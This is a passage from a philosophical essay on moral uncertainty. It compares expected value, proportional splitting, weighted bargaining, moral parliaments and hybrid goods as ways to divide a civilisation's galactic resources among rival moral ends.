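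Baker gives a smaller example. On a moderate theory with a credence of 0.99999, one option is worth 10 and another 5. On a fanatical theory with a credence of 0.00001, the first is worth 5 and the second a million. The expected values are about 10 and 15, so the option favored by the fanatical theory is chosen.

One answer is to have very low credence in theories with absurdly high stakes, which Greaves and Ord think is reasonable anyway. But the credences have to fall fast enough as the stakes rise. Suppose someone gives half her credence in hedonism to the ordinary version, a quarter to a version with twice the stakes, an eighth to a version with four times the stakes, and so on. Every version adds the same amount to the expected stakes, so the total is infinite. If she treats pluralism the same way, she has two infinite totals to compare. Baker argues that we have little basis for choosing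 these credences, because a theory and its magnified versions recommend the same acts for the same reasons and are equally simple.

Stakes are even harder to compare when some theories treat certain acts as infinitely wrong. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine Doug, who could save ten lives by lying and has 1% credence that lying is absolutely wrong. If absolutely wrong means infinitely bad, he must let the ten people die. But Doug should also have some credence that letting them die is infinitely wrong, so neither option has a definite expected value. They reply that improbable infinite outcomes cause the same trouble under uncertainty about ordinary facts, and that the best solution there will probably work here too. They add that Doug might be unsure how to compare absolutism with utilitarianism. Perhaps lying is equally bad on both theories, and saving a life is infinitely less important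 on absolutism than on utilitarianism. If his credence in that comparison is even a ninety-ninth of his credence in absolutism, he should lie.

Baker doubts that solutions for ordinary uncertainty carry over easily to moral uncertainty. One solution is to cap the values that enter the calculation. With a cap of 100, the moderate theory wins in Baker's example. But suppose an option is worth 100,000 on a theory with 49% credence, and its rival is worth 10,000 on a theory with 51%. Both capped values end up close to 100, so the rival wins narrowly, which seems wrong. Baker also argues that normalising by variance or range avoids fanaticism only by giving up sensitivity to stakes, which made expected value attractive.

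Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, keep the common scale and change how the values are combined. They prove that a theory with any nonzero credence can dominate expected value across theories, and propose ranking options by their credence-weighted median value or by an average that leaves out the most extreme values. The median can't be fanatical, but it lets any theory with more than half the credence decide the ranking. At 51% credence in the linear end and 49% in the satiable one, the satiable end would get nothing. That is a worse result than expected value gives for any K in the table except a million.

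### Population ethics

Domination is easiest to see in questions about how many people should exist. Suppose a population of N people has an average well-being of 10, and we could add one person with a well-being of 5. The total would rise by 5 whatever the size of the population, but the average would fall by only 5/(N + 1). With 1% credence in the total view and 99% in the average view, and the same unit for both, adding the person is better once N exceeds 98. Choosing a larger unit for the average view only raises the population size at which this happens. If the unit were a million times larger, N would have to exceed about 99 million.

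Greaves and Ord prove this for a wide range of theories, including variable value views and views that count only people who already exist. Under uncertainty, adding people who lower average wellbeing is therefore more likely to count as an improvement the larger the population is, whereas under a variable value view it is less likely.

They also check whether this would happen at realistic sizes. They assume that the total view and a view that counts only existing people place the same value on helping someone who already exists. Suppose seven billion people each give up 0.1% of their lifetime well-being to reduce the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and humanity would otherwise last a million years at seven billion people per century. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the other view, so the sacrifice is worth making if credence in the total view is more than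 about 1% of credence in its rival.

Greaves and Ord imagine settling 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each, with a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life on each planet. Doing so would lower everyone's quality of life by 10% for a century. The ratio of stakes in this case is a hundred million. Even ten planets lasting a thousand years each would give a ratio of about 50. Under variance or range normalisation, the total view might not dominate, depending on the details.

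Greaves and Ord admit that these results might count against taking expected value across theories. The method also implies that an enormous population whose lives are only slightly better than a certain threshold can be better than any population of wonderful lives, even for someone with almost no credence in the total view. But people sensibly insure their houses against fire when its probability is well under 1%, and Greaves and Ord think an honest inquirer's credence in the total view should probably be at least that high. They therefore suggest changing the method only for extreme cases.

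Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical-level view with a fixed level of α should act as though she had 50% credence in a critical level of α/5. Creating lives with welfare below α/5 would then count as a loss, which matters for any plan to fill galaxies with as many minimally happy minds as possible.

For the surplus, the total view outweighs views that count only existing people, but this is less troubling than it sounds. Humans already have generous lives, so on those views it hardly matters what happens to the remaining galaxies. The total view's greater weight also doesn't favour any one of the three ends, because each has versions that add up value across lives. On those versions the stakes grow with the number of galaxies, so no end comes to dominate the others just because the universe is large.

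## Is there a case for splitting when every view is linear?

Suppose the decision-maker can compare stakes across the hedonistic, pluralist and perfectionist views, and the whole surplus is worth the same on each. Suppose also that value is linear on all three, and that her credences are again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Expected value then favours giving every galaxy to the hedonistic end. The table compares this with a split in proportion to her credences.

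| Correct view | Credence | Value of going all-in on hedonism | Value of a 50/30/20 split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pluralist | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Perfectionist | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Expected value | | 0.50 | 0.38 |

With 20 billion galaxies at stake, the gap between 0.5 and 0.38 amounts to 2.4 billion galaxies put to their best use. In return, the decision-maker avoids a 50% chance of wasting the entire surplus, but she also gives up a 50% chance of getting everything right and can never achieve more than half of the possible value.

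How much she loses by splitting depends on her credences. If she spread her credence evenly over ten views, she would lose nothing, because either policy would yield 0.1. The loss is largest when she strongly favours one view and scatters the rest of her credence over many others. If she had 50% credence in hedonism and 0.5% in each of a hundred other views, giving everything to hedonism would yield 0.5, while a proportional split would yield about 0.25.

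### Jane's fortune

Jane wants to give away her fortune, but she is torn between two moral theories. One implies that she should pay for deworming pills for distant children, the other that she should support local soup kitchens. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should fund both, dividing the money in proportion to her credence in each theory, as Proportionality requires. They add that some large donors already do something similar, including Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, who have promised to give away billions.

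Maximizing expected value gives a different answer. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in the first theory, on which a dollar does five times as much good in deworming as in soup kitchens, and 40% in the second, on which the ratio is reversed. If she spends d% of her budget on deworming, the expected value is 260 + 0.8d. Each percentage point she moves to deworming adds 0.8, so she should spend everything on deworming, for an expected value of 340. The 60/40 split yields 308.

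Kaczmarek and colleagues count this against expected value, but someone who trusts expected value could equally count it against the intuition. Kaczmarek and colleagues also give two other reasons to doubt expected value. One is the familiar worry that rival moral views may not be comparable on a common scale, which has no force here because the stakes are known to be equal. The other is that a method designed to find the best gamble seems less suitable for moral uncertainty than one designed to find the best compromise.

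Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, adds a third reason. Someone who bets on thousands of dice rolls will almost certainly do best by maximising expected value each time, because good and bad luck average out. But moral errors don't average out. If hedonism is wrong about one galaxy, it is wrong about all the similar ones, so 20 billion bets on hedonism win or lose together. This removes one argument for maximising expected value but doesn't supply one for splitting, and people also use expected value for one-off risks, where nothing averages out.

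### Theories as property owners

Lloyd's positive case for Proportionality starts from scarcity. A person with unlimited money could fund every charity that any plausible theory recommended, so her moral doubts would not matter. Societies also face scarcity, and many handle it with property rights and trade. Lloyd suggests imagining that each moral theory has an owner who is certain it is true. Each owner starts with a share of the decision-maker's resources equal to the decision-maker's credence in that theory, and may spend or trade it. Plant (2022) had a similar idea in *Wheeling and dealing*, and Kaczmarek and colleagues call their joint version the Moral Marketplace Theory.

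If the owners have nothing to offer one another, each spends her own share and the result is Proportionality. Jane's two owners are in this position, and so are the owners of three linear ends that call for different uses of the same galaxies. The owners depart from Proportionality only when a deal would benefit everyone who makes it.

This avoids some bad results of dividing resources strictly in proportion to credence. Suppose Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. Half her money would go to a fertility charity and half to contraception, and the two would cancel out. The owners of the two halves would both prefer malaria nets, so they agree to buy those instead. In another case, animals are trapped in two flooding mineshafts, and partly blocking both shafts would kill everything inside. A decision-maker who divided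 her bricks in proportion to credence would partly block both, but no owner would agree to that.

The weak point of the market analogy is the initial endowment. When people divide an inheritance, each has a claim to a fair share because each will be better or worse off, which isn't true of moral theories. A credence of 0.3 is an estimate of how likely a theory is to be true, and the analogy doesn't explain why it should entitle the theory to six billion galaxies. Someone who accepts the analogy has already accepted most of Proportionality.

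Defenders can reply that endowments stop any view from being shut out. This is attractive because respectable opinion has often been wrong about morality. But every view with any credence would get an endowment. A view with one chance in a million of being right would get 20,000 galaxies, and a crank theory with one chance in a billion would get 20.

Another problem arises when an owner doesn't care how her share is used. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss George, who could save a child's life with the money he has set aside for his dream car. He mostly believes a common-sense morality that permits either choice, but he has some credence in a utilitarianism that requires him to donate. They conclude that George may keep the common-sense owner's share or give it away, because that owner doesn't mind which happens. Now suppose the decision-maker has 20% credence in the view that only existing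 people matter. With humans already provided for, that owner has no use for her four billion galaxies. By the same reasoning, the decision-maker may give them to the other ends or leave them unused, but it is hard to believe that the two are equally appropriate.

### Weighted bargaining

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also imagine theories bargaining, but without giving them property. They use a solution that the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. For each possible agreement, one takes each party's gain over the fallback, which is what happens if nobody agrees, and multiplies the gains together. The best agreement has the highest product. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each gain to the power of the credence in that theory, so likelier theories count for more:

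(u₁ − d₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − d₂)^p₂ × …

Here u is the value of the agreement on a theory, d is the value of the fallback, and p is the credence.

Suppose the three ends are linear and the fallback is that each gets nothing. The value of each end is then its share x, and the decision-maker should maximise x₁^0.5 × x₂^0.3 × x₃^0.2. The division that maximises this product also maximises its logarithm,

0.5 ln x₁ + 0.3 ln x₂ + 0.2 ln x₃.

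When value is logarithmic, maximising expected value means maximising the same sum, so p/x must again be equal for every end, and the best shares equal the credences. Here, however, each end's value is linear in resources, and the logarithm comes from how the rule combines the ends. The 50/30/20 split gives a product of 0.357, a 60/25/15 split gives 0.350, and giving everything to one end gives zero.

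The best division does not depend on how much is at stake on each view. If the surplus were worth a thousand times more on the pluralist view, every product would be multiplied by the same number, 1,000^0.3, and the best division would still be 50/30/20. Defenders see this as a major advantage because it removes the need to compare stakes across theories and prevents a high-stakes theory with tiny credence from taking everything.

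But it is an advantage only if the stakes can't be compared. Lloyd considers a decision-maker who moves her credence from one theory to another that is identical except that everything matters a hundred times more. Under the property-rights approach, her choices shouldn't change. Lloyd's preferred response is to deny that such comparisons make sense. Anyone who accepts the common scale assumed in this section can't use that response, and if she followed the property-rights approach she would be ignoring information she has about the stakes.

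### Where bargaining and Proportionality part

The two approaches agree when every end is linear but differ greatly when one isn't. With equal credence in the earlier linear and satiable ends, Proportionality gives each half the galaxies. The satiable end then gets ten billion, although 276,000 would satisfy it almost completely.

Under weighted bargaining with nothing as the fallback, the satiable end's share b should maximise

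0.5 ln(1 − e^(−b/s)) + 0.5 ln(1 − b),

where s is one millionth, as before. Setting the two rates of change equal gives e^(b/s) = 1 + (1 − b)/s, so b is about s·ln(1/s), or 14 millionths. This is almost exactly the share that maximises expected value when both ends have equal stakes. With unequal stakes the results can differ, because raising the linear end's stakes a millionfold takes everything from the satiable end under expected value and changes nothing under bargaining.

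The property-rights approach could do better than an even split if the satiable end's owner wanted something else. She might trade her spare galaxies for a say in some other decision, such as a law that binds every galaxy. If she wants nothing else, the linear end's owner has nothing to offer her, and expected value is 0.75, compared with 0.99999 for the bargained division.

Lloyd objects to weighted bargaining for a related reason. Suppose we have 60% credence in a theory on which value grows with the square root of resources, and 40% in a rival on which value is linear. If both get nothing when bargaining fails, the first theory gets only 43% of the resources. If failure instead leads to a lottery for all the resources, with each theory's chance of winning equal to its credence, the first theory gets about half. Its representative accepts less than 60% because she dislikes the gamble she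 would face without a deal, and Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should lose resources for being risk-averse.

Whether the objection succeeds depends on why the curve bends. If more resources would add little value according to the theory, a smaller share loses little, and taking galaxies from a satiable end seems sensible. If each galaxy is as valuable as the last and the theory merely forbids gambling, a smaller share is a real loss. The formula can't distinguish the two cases, because its value functions are built from choices between gambles.

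### Choosing the fallback

In a real negotiation, the fallback is what happens if talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt admit that there is no equivalent when the bargainers are theories in one person's head, and suggest choosing whichever fallback gives sensible results. Their candidates include the worst available outcome for each theory, a lottery weighted by credence, and whatever would happen if the decision-maker did nothing.

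For three linear ends, the first two candidates both lead to 50/30/20, but the third may not. Suppose that settlers would give 40% of the galaxies to the pluralist end if nobody intervened, and would leave the rest unused. Each end then keeps its fallback share and gets a fraction of the remaining 60% equal to its credence. The pluralist end gets 40% plus 30% of the remaining 60%, which is 58%, and the final division is 30/58/12.

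A bad enough fallback can even let a low-credence theory take over, which bargaining was supposed to prevent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that a theory with 1% credence can dominate if disagreement would be terrible on the other theory but not on the 1% theory. With two linear ends, this happens when, on the 99% view, failing to agree is 99 times as bad as getting the whole surplus is good. Every galaxy then goes to the 1% view. Nobody would choose such a fallback on purpose, but the example shows that the result can depend heavily on the choice of fallback.

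### A vote in the moral parliament

The moral parliament is older than either of these. Bostrom described it in a 2009 blog post, *Moral Uncertainty – Towards a Solution?*, as a metaphor that was not literally correct. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain and then vote. In Bostrom's example, someone with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism might live selfishly but give part of her income to research on existential risks, because the utilitarian delegates would give up their influence on other issues in exchange for that.

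In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) develop the idea using proportional chances voting, in which an option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. This gives small parties some bargaining power and majorities a reason to look for compromises. To prevent an option that almost everyone dislikes from winning, they adopt a trick from Bostrom's post, in which the delegates believe that a lottery will decide but the option with the most votes actually wins.

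Suppose a parliament of 50 hedonists, 30 pluralists and 20 perfectionists is deciding what to do with the surplus. Value is linear in resources for all of them, so the pluralists, for example, value a 30% chance of getting every galaxy exactly as much as getting 30% of the galaxies for certain. The delegates therefore have no reason to prefer a 50/30/20 split to a lottery with the same odds. They might still agree to split, but if they don't and each votes for her own end, the hedonists have the most votes and the hedonistic end gets everything.

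How finely one divides the theories can also matter. Newberry and Ord point out that giving utilitarianism 90 delegates is the same as giving ten versions of it nine each, as long as they all agree about the choice. But if two versions of hedonism with 25 delegates each disagree about which minds to build, and every delegate votes for her favourite option, the 30 pluralists get the whole cosmos, just as they could under My Favourite Theory. Weighted bargaining and Proportionality avoid this, because two linear versions together get the same total as a single undivided version would, whether or not they agree.

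Newberry and Ord concede that parliamentary decisions can go round in circles. Imagine three equally large parties dividing the surplus by majority vote:

- A 50/50/0 split beats an equal split, because the first two parties gain.
- 60/0/40 beats 50/50/0, because the first and third gain.
- 80/10/10 beats 60/0/40, because the first and second gain.
- An equal split beats 80/10/10, because the second and third gain.

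The final division would depend on when the voting stopped.

Giving each theory influence in proportion to its credence doesn't guarantee it a proportional share of resources. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) tried to build proportional influence into software agents that learn by trial and error in simple versions of the trolley problem. In one method, each theory has a limited number of votes to use over a series of decisions. They found that an action can't win unless some theory ranks it first, even if it is the best compromise. In another, the agent applies variance normalisation and picks the action with the highest credence-weighted total. Applied to the surplus, this second method would give everything to the hedonistic end, since three linear ends vary equally across the possible divisions.

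### One decision or twenty billion

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who faces two unrelated choices. She can kill one person or let two die, and she can give a million dollars to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She gives equal credence to a total utilitarianism on which the money matters most and a common-sense morality on which the killing matters most. If she treats the choices separately, under weighted bargaining she should toss a coin for each, because the two theories conflict and are equally likely. If she treats them as one choice, she can follow each theory on the question that matters more to it, letting two die and giving the money to reducing extinction risk. This is nearly the best combination on both theories.

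Lloyd's approach lets owners make contracts about future decisions, which has the same effect. In one of his examples, a decision-maker has 100 units to spend now and another 100 later. Two theories are equally likely, and a different occasion matters much more under each. The total is worth 750 to each owner if they spend separately, and 1,100 if each gives up her share on the occasion that matters less to her.

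Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it is a serious problem that the answer depends on an apparently arbitrary grouping of decisions. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the grouping isn't arbitrary, because a person's options are the plans she can decide on at the time. Jenny can easily decide both questions together, but nobody can plan her entire life at once. On this account, a civilisation with vast minds should group far more decisions together than Jenny could, and should probably divide all the galaxies in one plan.

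How the resources are grouped matters a great deal if the decision-maker uses lotteries, which Lloyd proposes for resources that come in indivisible units. With one lottery for the whole surplus, a single end gets everything. With a separate lottery for each of 20 billion galaxies, the hedonistic end gets ten billion, give or take about 70,000, so the result is practically a 50/30/20 split. But if the decision-maker picks the most likely winner of each lottery instead of drawing it, the hedonistic end gets every galaxy, whether there is one lottery or 20 billion. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider both drawing a lottery and picking its most likely winner for choices that can't be divided, such as whether to push a man in front of a trolley to save two others. They report that one co-author finds randomising plausible there and another finds it "wildly unattractive".

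### Caution about moral error

Many people who like splitting would say that they don't want to risk everything on one moral theory. A decision-maker can be cautious in this way without imagining any bargaining, by applying a function that rises less and less steeply to each view's value before weighting by credence. A large gain on one view then doesn't make up for a total loss on another. Three linear ends get the same shares as ends whose own value curves in that way, which are 66/24/10 for a square root and 50/30/20 for a logarithm.

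Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that weighted bargaining works like the logarithm, except that it applies the logarithm to the expected value on each theory, after averaging over ordinary chances. It is therefore risk-averse about which theory is true but risk-neutral about everything else.

As a result, weighted bargaining ranks a 50/30/20 split as equal to a single lottery in which the three ends have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of getting everything. The chance that the correct end wins this lottery is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2², or 38%. The decision-maker therefore has a 62% chance of wasting the whole surplus, compared with 50% if she gives it all to the hedonistic end. Weighted bargaining nevertheless ranks the lottery higher. Anyone who wants to split so that a single mistake can't waste everything should find this ranking unacceptable.

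Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that people who want to split their donations would generally not be just as happy to toss a weighted coin instead. Lloyd is less sure he shares this intuition. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged bargaining inferior to at least one version of expected value, though they no longer call it clearly inferior in the published version, according to Kaczmarek and colleagues.

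The obvious repair is to apply the cautious function to each possible outcome instead of to the average. The lottery then scores worse than the split, as it should. But the decision-maker also becomes cautious about ordinary risks, which can lead her to choose an option that is worse on every theory she takes seriously. Suppose a safe method would certainly settle 80% of the galaxies, and a riskier one has an 85% chance of settling all of them and a 15% chance of settling none. She will divide whatever is settled in the same proportions either way. The risky method is better on all three linear theories, by 0.85 to 0.8. But if the cautious function is a square root, the safe method scores 0.89 and the risky one 0.85, so she chooses the safe one. Gustafsson gave up My Favourite Theory because it could lead someone to follow a plan that was worse on every theory she believed possible, and this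 repair has the same fault.

A decision-maker could try to use a more complicated formula that is cautious only about moral error, but she would still have to choose how cautious to be. If she were only slightly cautious, she would give the hedonistic end almost everything, and if she considered only the worst case, she would give each end a third, regardless of her credence in it. Splitting in proportion to credence falls between these extremes, but caution alone gives no reason to choose it over other splits.

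### From one donor to the whole cosmos

The argument for Proportionality relies heavily on the judgement that Jane should fund both charities, so it matters whether that judgement is reliable and whether it applies to other cases. Lloyd raises the possibility that it is only a bias, like that of the many retirement savers who divide their money equally among whatever funds their provider offers. Offered four bond funds and one stock fund, they often put four-fifths into bonds, and if the numbers are reversed, they put four-fifths into stocks, regardless of their own interests. Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection far better than any similar intuition about ordinary risk. That may be true of him, but he is reporting only his own experience, and other people who reflect carefully reach the opposite conclusion.

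Jane's situation also differs from the cosmic one in a way that could explain the intuition. She is one donor among millions, so if she gives everything to another cause, other people will still fund soup kitchens. Whoever controls the whole surplus has no fellow donors, so any end they don't fund gets nothing. This seems to make splitting more attractive in the cosmic case than in Jane's.

Jane's beneficiaries, however, already exist. Hungry people at the soup kitchen and children with worms can each complain if she ignores them, and she may want to split partly so that she does something for both. Once humans are provided for, most of the minds that would benefit from the surplus don't exist yet. If the decision-maker fills the galaxies with blissful minds and pluralism is true, the universe will be less valuable than it could have been, but no existing pluralist civilisation will have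 been passed over. Fairness between claimants is therefore no longer a reason to divide the surplus.

Real charities also have diminishing returns, at least eventually, and people who consider Jane's case may be unable to set this aside even when told to. Kaczmarek and colleagues assume that her money is small compared with what the world already spends, so that returns are roughly constant. We can't assume that the surplus is small in this way. On a linear view, splitting the cosmos differs from splitting a single donation only in scale, which is no reason to treat the two cases differently. So if someone feels a stronger pull towards splitting the cosmos, she most likely doesn't value galaxies linearly, and expected value may already support a split for her without Proportionality.

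A decision-maker who still can't choose between expected value and Proportionality is unsure about the rules themselves, and Lloyd warns of a regress here. If moral doubt should be treated like factual doubt, and she is unsure how much risk to accept in factual matters, she must also be unsure how to handle moral doubt, then how to handle that doubt, and so on. Lloyd thinks she can avoid the regress by rejecting the analogy between the two kinds of doubt and being certain of the property-rights approach, but nothing obliges her to be certain of it.

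Suppose she gives each rule a credence of one half. She could compromise by averaging 100/0/0 and 50/30/20 to get 75/15/10, but that would use Proportionality to choose between the rules. To use expected value instead, she would need to know how bad it is to follow the wrong rule. If the loss is just the value she expects to forgo, mistakenly following Proportionality loses 0.12, but Proportionality gives no corresponding figure for mistakenly going all-in.

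## Can one use of resources serve several ends?

The case against splitting resources among linear ends assumed that resources spent on one end add nothing to the others. But a civilisation might fill its galaxies with something that hedonists, pluralists and perfectionists all value, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call a hybrid good. In their example, hedonists care only about bliss, another group cares mainly about wisdom, and the two agree to create one society whose members are very blissful and very wise. If that society would satisfy both groups almost fully, their views are "resource-compatible", even if each group finds the other's favourite world nearly worthless.

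### How good a hybrid has to be

Suppose n linear ends are equally credible, and filling every galaxy with the hybrid would achieve a fraction h of the maximum value on each view. An equal split gives each end 1/n of the galaxies, so it achieves 1/n of the maximum on every view. Giving everything to one end has the same expected value. The hybrid is better than either if h is greater than 1/n, which is a half for two ends and a third for three.

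When one end is more credible than the rest, a hybrid that scores the same on every view needs a higher score to be worth choosing. With credences of 0.5 in the hedonistic view, 0.3 in the pluralist view and 0.2 in the perfectionist view, devoting everything to the hedonistic end has an expected value of 0.5, so such a hybrid must score more than 0.5. A hybrid can also have unequal scores. One that scores 0.9 on the hedonistic view, 0.6 on the pluralist view and 0.3 on the perfectionist view has an expected value of 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.69. Someone who maximises expected value would devote the whole surplus to this hybrid rather than split it, even though it may not be the best use on any of the three views.

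Combining bliss and wisdom in one mind may not save energy. Suppose a blissful mind uses 1 unit of energy, a wise mind uses 10, and a mind that is both uses 11. A given amount of energy then supports one-eleventh of the hedonist's maximum number of blissful minds and ten-elevenths of the perfectionist's maximum number of wise ones. These fractions add up to 1, and dividing the energy between separate blissful and wise minds gives the same total. Combining them helps only if the combined mind uses less energy than one of each. That could happen if both kinds of mind need the same energy-intensive parts, such as memory or a continuing sense of self. But a mind built purely for bliss may not need a memory, and intense bliss may interfere with thinking, which would make the combined mind use more energy.

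The pluralist wants several goods in each life, so her ideal is already partly a hybrid. Suppose hedonists and perfectionists both value her galaxies at a fraction f of their own ideal, and otherwise nobody values galaxies devoted to a rival end. Giving everything to the pluralist end is then worth 0.3 + 0.7f, which is more than the 0.5 from giving everything to hedonism if f is above about 0.29. A decision-maker who thinks hedonism is the most likely view could therefore have good reason to give everything to the pluralist end.

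In Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor point out that even an excellent hybrid has limited benefits. If two people each own a galaxy and both fill it with a design that is 99.999% ideal for both of them, each gets the value of two galaxies instead of one. A hundredfold gain would require a design that is nearly ideal on a hundred views.

### Why the best hybrid may be poor

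MacAskill and Moorhouse expect hybrids between linear views to score badly, because they think value per unit of resources is fat-tailed. Wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes all have this pattern. They add that someone unsure whether the tail is fat should still expect a fat one, because the possibility of extreme values strongly affects the average. If each view's best arrangement is very specific, a compromise between two views probably loses most of the value on both.

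A made-up example shows how much the tail of the value distribution matters. Suppose engineers could build a trillion different designs, and a design's value on one moral view is independent of its value on another. Only about one design will be in the top millionth on two views at once, and that is roughly the best hybrid. If value follows a bell curve and an average design is worth nothing, each view's favourite is about 7.03 standard deviations above the average and the hybrid about 4.75, so on each view the hybrid is worth 0.68 times as much as the favourite. If instead the logarithm of value follows the bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, the hybrid is worth e^(4.75 − 7.03), or 0.10, times as much.

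| | Two views | Three views |
|---|---|---|
| Best hybrid, value on a bell curve | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Best hybrid, logarithm of value on a bell curve | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Equal split | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The hybrid easily beats the split in the first row and loses badly in the second. The result also depends on the assumption that the views are unrelated. If the logarithms of a design's values on two views had a correlation of 0.8, the best hybrid in the fat-tailed case would score about 0.59, just enough to beat an equal split.

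The correlation between how well resources serve different moral ends is probably high at present, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to weaken as technology lets people pursue each end more precisely. A life designed for more and more pleasure might turn into an undifferentiated state of bliss, with hardly any preferences left. Someone who thinks a good life consists in getting what one wants would see little value in it. This is plausible at the extremes, but it leaves open how much a hedonist would lose by stopping short of them.

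Davidson and colleagues imagine two galaxy owners, one who values pleasure and one who values freedom. Each could add some of what the other values while giving up only a little of what they value themselves. Suppose designs lie on a scale from 0, the hedonist's ideal, to 1, the freedom lover's, and a design's value to each owner falls with the square of its distance from that owner's ideal. Moving the hedonist's galaxy to 0.1 loses her 1% of its value and gives the freedom lover 19% of what he could get from it. At 0.5, each gets 75%. If value instead halved with every tenth of the scale, the design at 0.5 would give each only 3%. Hybrids therefore work well only if value falls slowly as a design moves away from each ideal.

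### What the survey of intense experiences can show

MacAskill and Moorhouse draw some of their evidence for sharp peaks from people's reports of their best experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect both men were exaggerating.

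The survey they cite comes from Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. In 2019 the two researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept 97 responses after removing 13 that probably came from bots. Respondents recalled their two most pleasurable experiences, rated both out of 10, and estimated how many times more intense the top one was. They then did the same for pain. The median estimate was two for both pleasure and pain.

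Gómez-Emilsson and Percy hypothesize that the most intense experiences are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. They reason that if the top experience is twice as intense as the next, about six more steps of that size would roughly cover that range. They also simulated people who drew 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences from a bell curve or a fat-tailed distribution, and the fat-tailed simulations matched respondents' answers more closely. More than 85% of respondents gave a larger ratio than their scores out of 10 implied. The researchers suspect that people squeeze very different experiences into the top of the scale because they run out of numbers.

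The survey is weak evidence for a hundredfold range. It was a small pilot that relied on memory, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy acknowledge that some respondents may exaggerate or struggle to put numbers on feelings. The extrapolation also assumes that the lower steps are as large as the top one, but in a fat-tailed distribution the largest gap tends to be at the top. Another objection is that feelings use energy, so evolution had no reason to make them stronger than necessary. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that the brain needs spare capacity for rare moments when many causes of pleasure or pain coincide.

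Even if the survey is right about intensity, hybrids could still do well. Respondents compared how strong their experiences were, but they could not know how much energy each one took or whether a designer could combine it with knowledge or friendship. Russell's ecstasy came from love, which pluralists also value, while Dostoevsky's came from a brain disorder. If the best pleasures a designer could create resemble Russell's, the galaxies a hedonist would choose may also be fairly good by a pluralist's standards, but if they resemble Dostoevsky's, the pluralist may value only the pleasure in them.

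### Trading near for far

When many people own the surplus, they can gain from trade if they want different parts of it, even without finding a single use that serves several ends. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a millionaire who wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. He can get most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most collectors would rather have his money. People can also trade for moral reasons. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about preventing littering, Bob might recycle in return for Annie not littering, and both would think the world had improved.

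Moorhouse and MacAskill expect some reasons for trade to survive in a technologically mature society. One group might want rocky planets to live on, and another might want to preserve the most beautiful parts of the cosmos. Others might care especially about our own solar system, or want resources soon to benefit people now alive. People could also trade because they differ in their attitudes to risk. If nobody knows whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy, cautious owners might sell their claims to it. Much of this trade would be in claims to galaxies that no ship has reached.

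*Stratified Utopia* (Nardo, 2025) applies the idea to the whole cosmos. Most people have what Nardo calls mundane values, such as raising children, going to parties and being admired by friends. These values concern things that happen near Earth and fairly soon, and modest resources satisfy them. Exotic values, such as maximising total well-being, are satisfied further as resources increase and apply equally to all places and times. Nardo suggests giving nearby resources to mundane values and distant ones to exotic values.

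Nardo gives a toy bargain between the two sides. All the nearby resources are worth 100 to the mundane side and 1 to the exotic side, while all the distant resources are worth 1 to the mundane side and 100 to the exotic side. If each side gets half of both, each scores 50 + 0.5 = 50.5. If each side gets all of the resources it values more and none of the others, each scores 100 out of a possible 101. Nash bargaining leads to this second division when the fallback is an even split of everything.

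The benefit depends on how much the two sides' tastes differ. If each side valued its preferred part at only 2 and the other part at 1, an even division would be worth 1.5 to each, and the trade would raise this to 2. If both sides valued the two parts equally, neither would gain by trading.

Nardo prefers this division to one by time, in which mundane values would control everything for a million years and exotic values would take over afterwards. Under a division by time, somebody would eventually arrive to convert Earth and the people living on it. But Nardo gives even the division by place only about a 5% chance of happening. Nardo gets this figure by multiplying a 75% chance that resources go to whoever values them most, a 50% chance that the two kinds of value have comparable influence, a 45% chance that their holders still want different resources by then, and a 30% chance that the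 arrangement lasts.

However, people with exotic values would still disagree about how to use the distant part. Nardo imagines the cosmos in ten levels, which become stranger with distance from Earth. Level 6 contains simulated people who value science, love and achievement. Level 7 contains non-human agents that pursue goals such as scientific discovery. Level 8 contains minds in the best possible states of welfare, perhaps huge numbers of tiny euphoric ones. These levels are close to the pluralist, perfectionist and hedonistic ends, respectively. But a pluralist has no more reason than a hedonist to prefer nearby galaxies, so trading near for far doesn't help decide how many galaxies each of these levels should get. It only separates ordinary human wants from everything else, and a small reserve for humans would already do that.

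People pursuing the three ends might still differ slightly in which resources they prefer. A perfectionist who wants one vast project would prefer large clusters of galaxies, which gravity will hold together as space expands. A hedonist whose ideal mind fits in a sugar cube could use isolated galaxies just as well. Suppose that clusters and isolated galaxies each make up half of what is available, that each person owns half of each kind, and that the perfectionist values clusters 20% more highly. Swapping his isolated galaxies for her clusters would make him 9% better off without making her worse off. The trade is worthwhile, but both would have only as many galaxies as before.

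### Goods that everyone values a little

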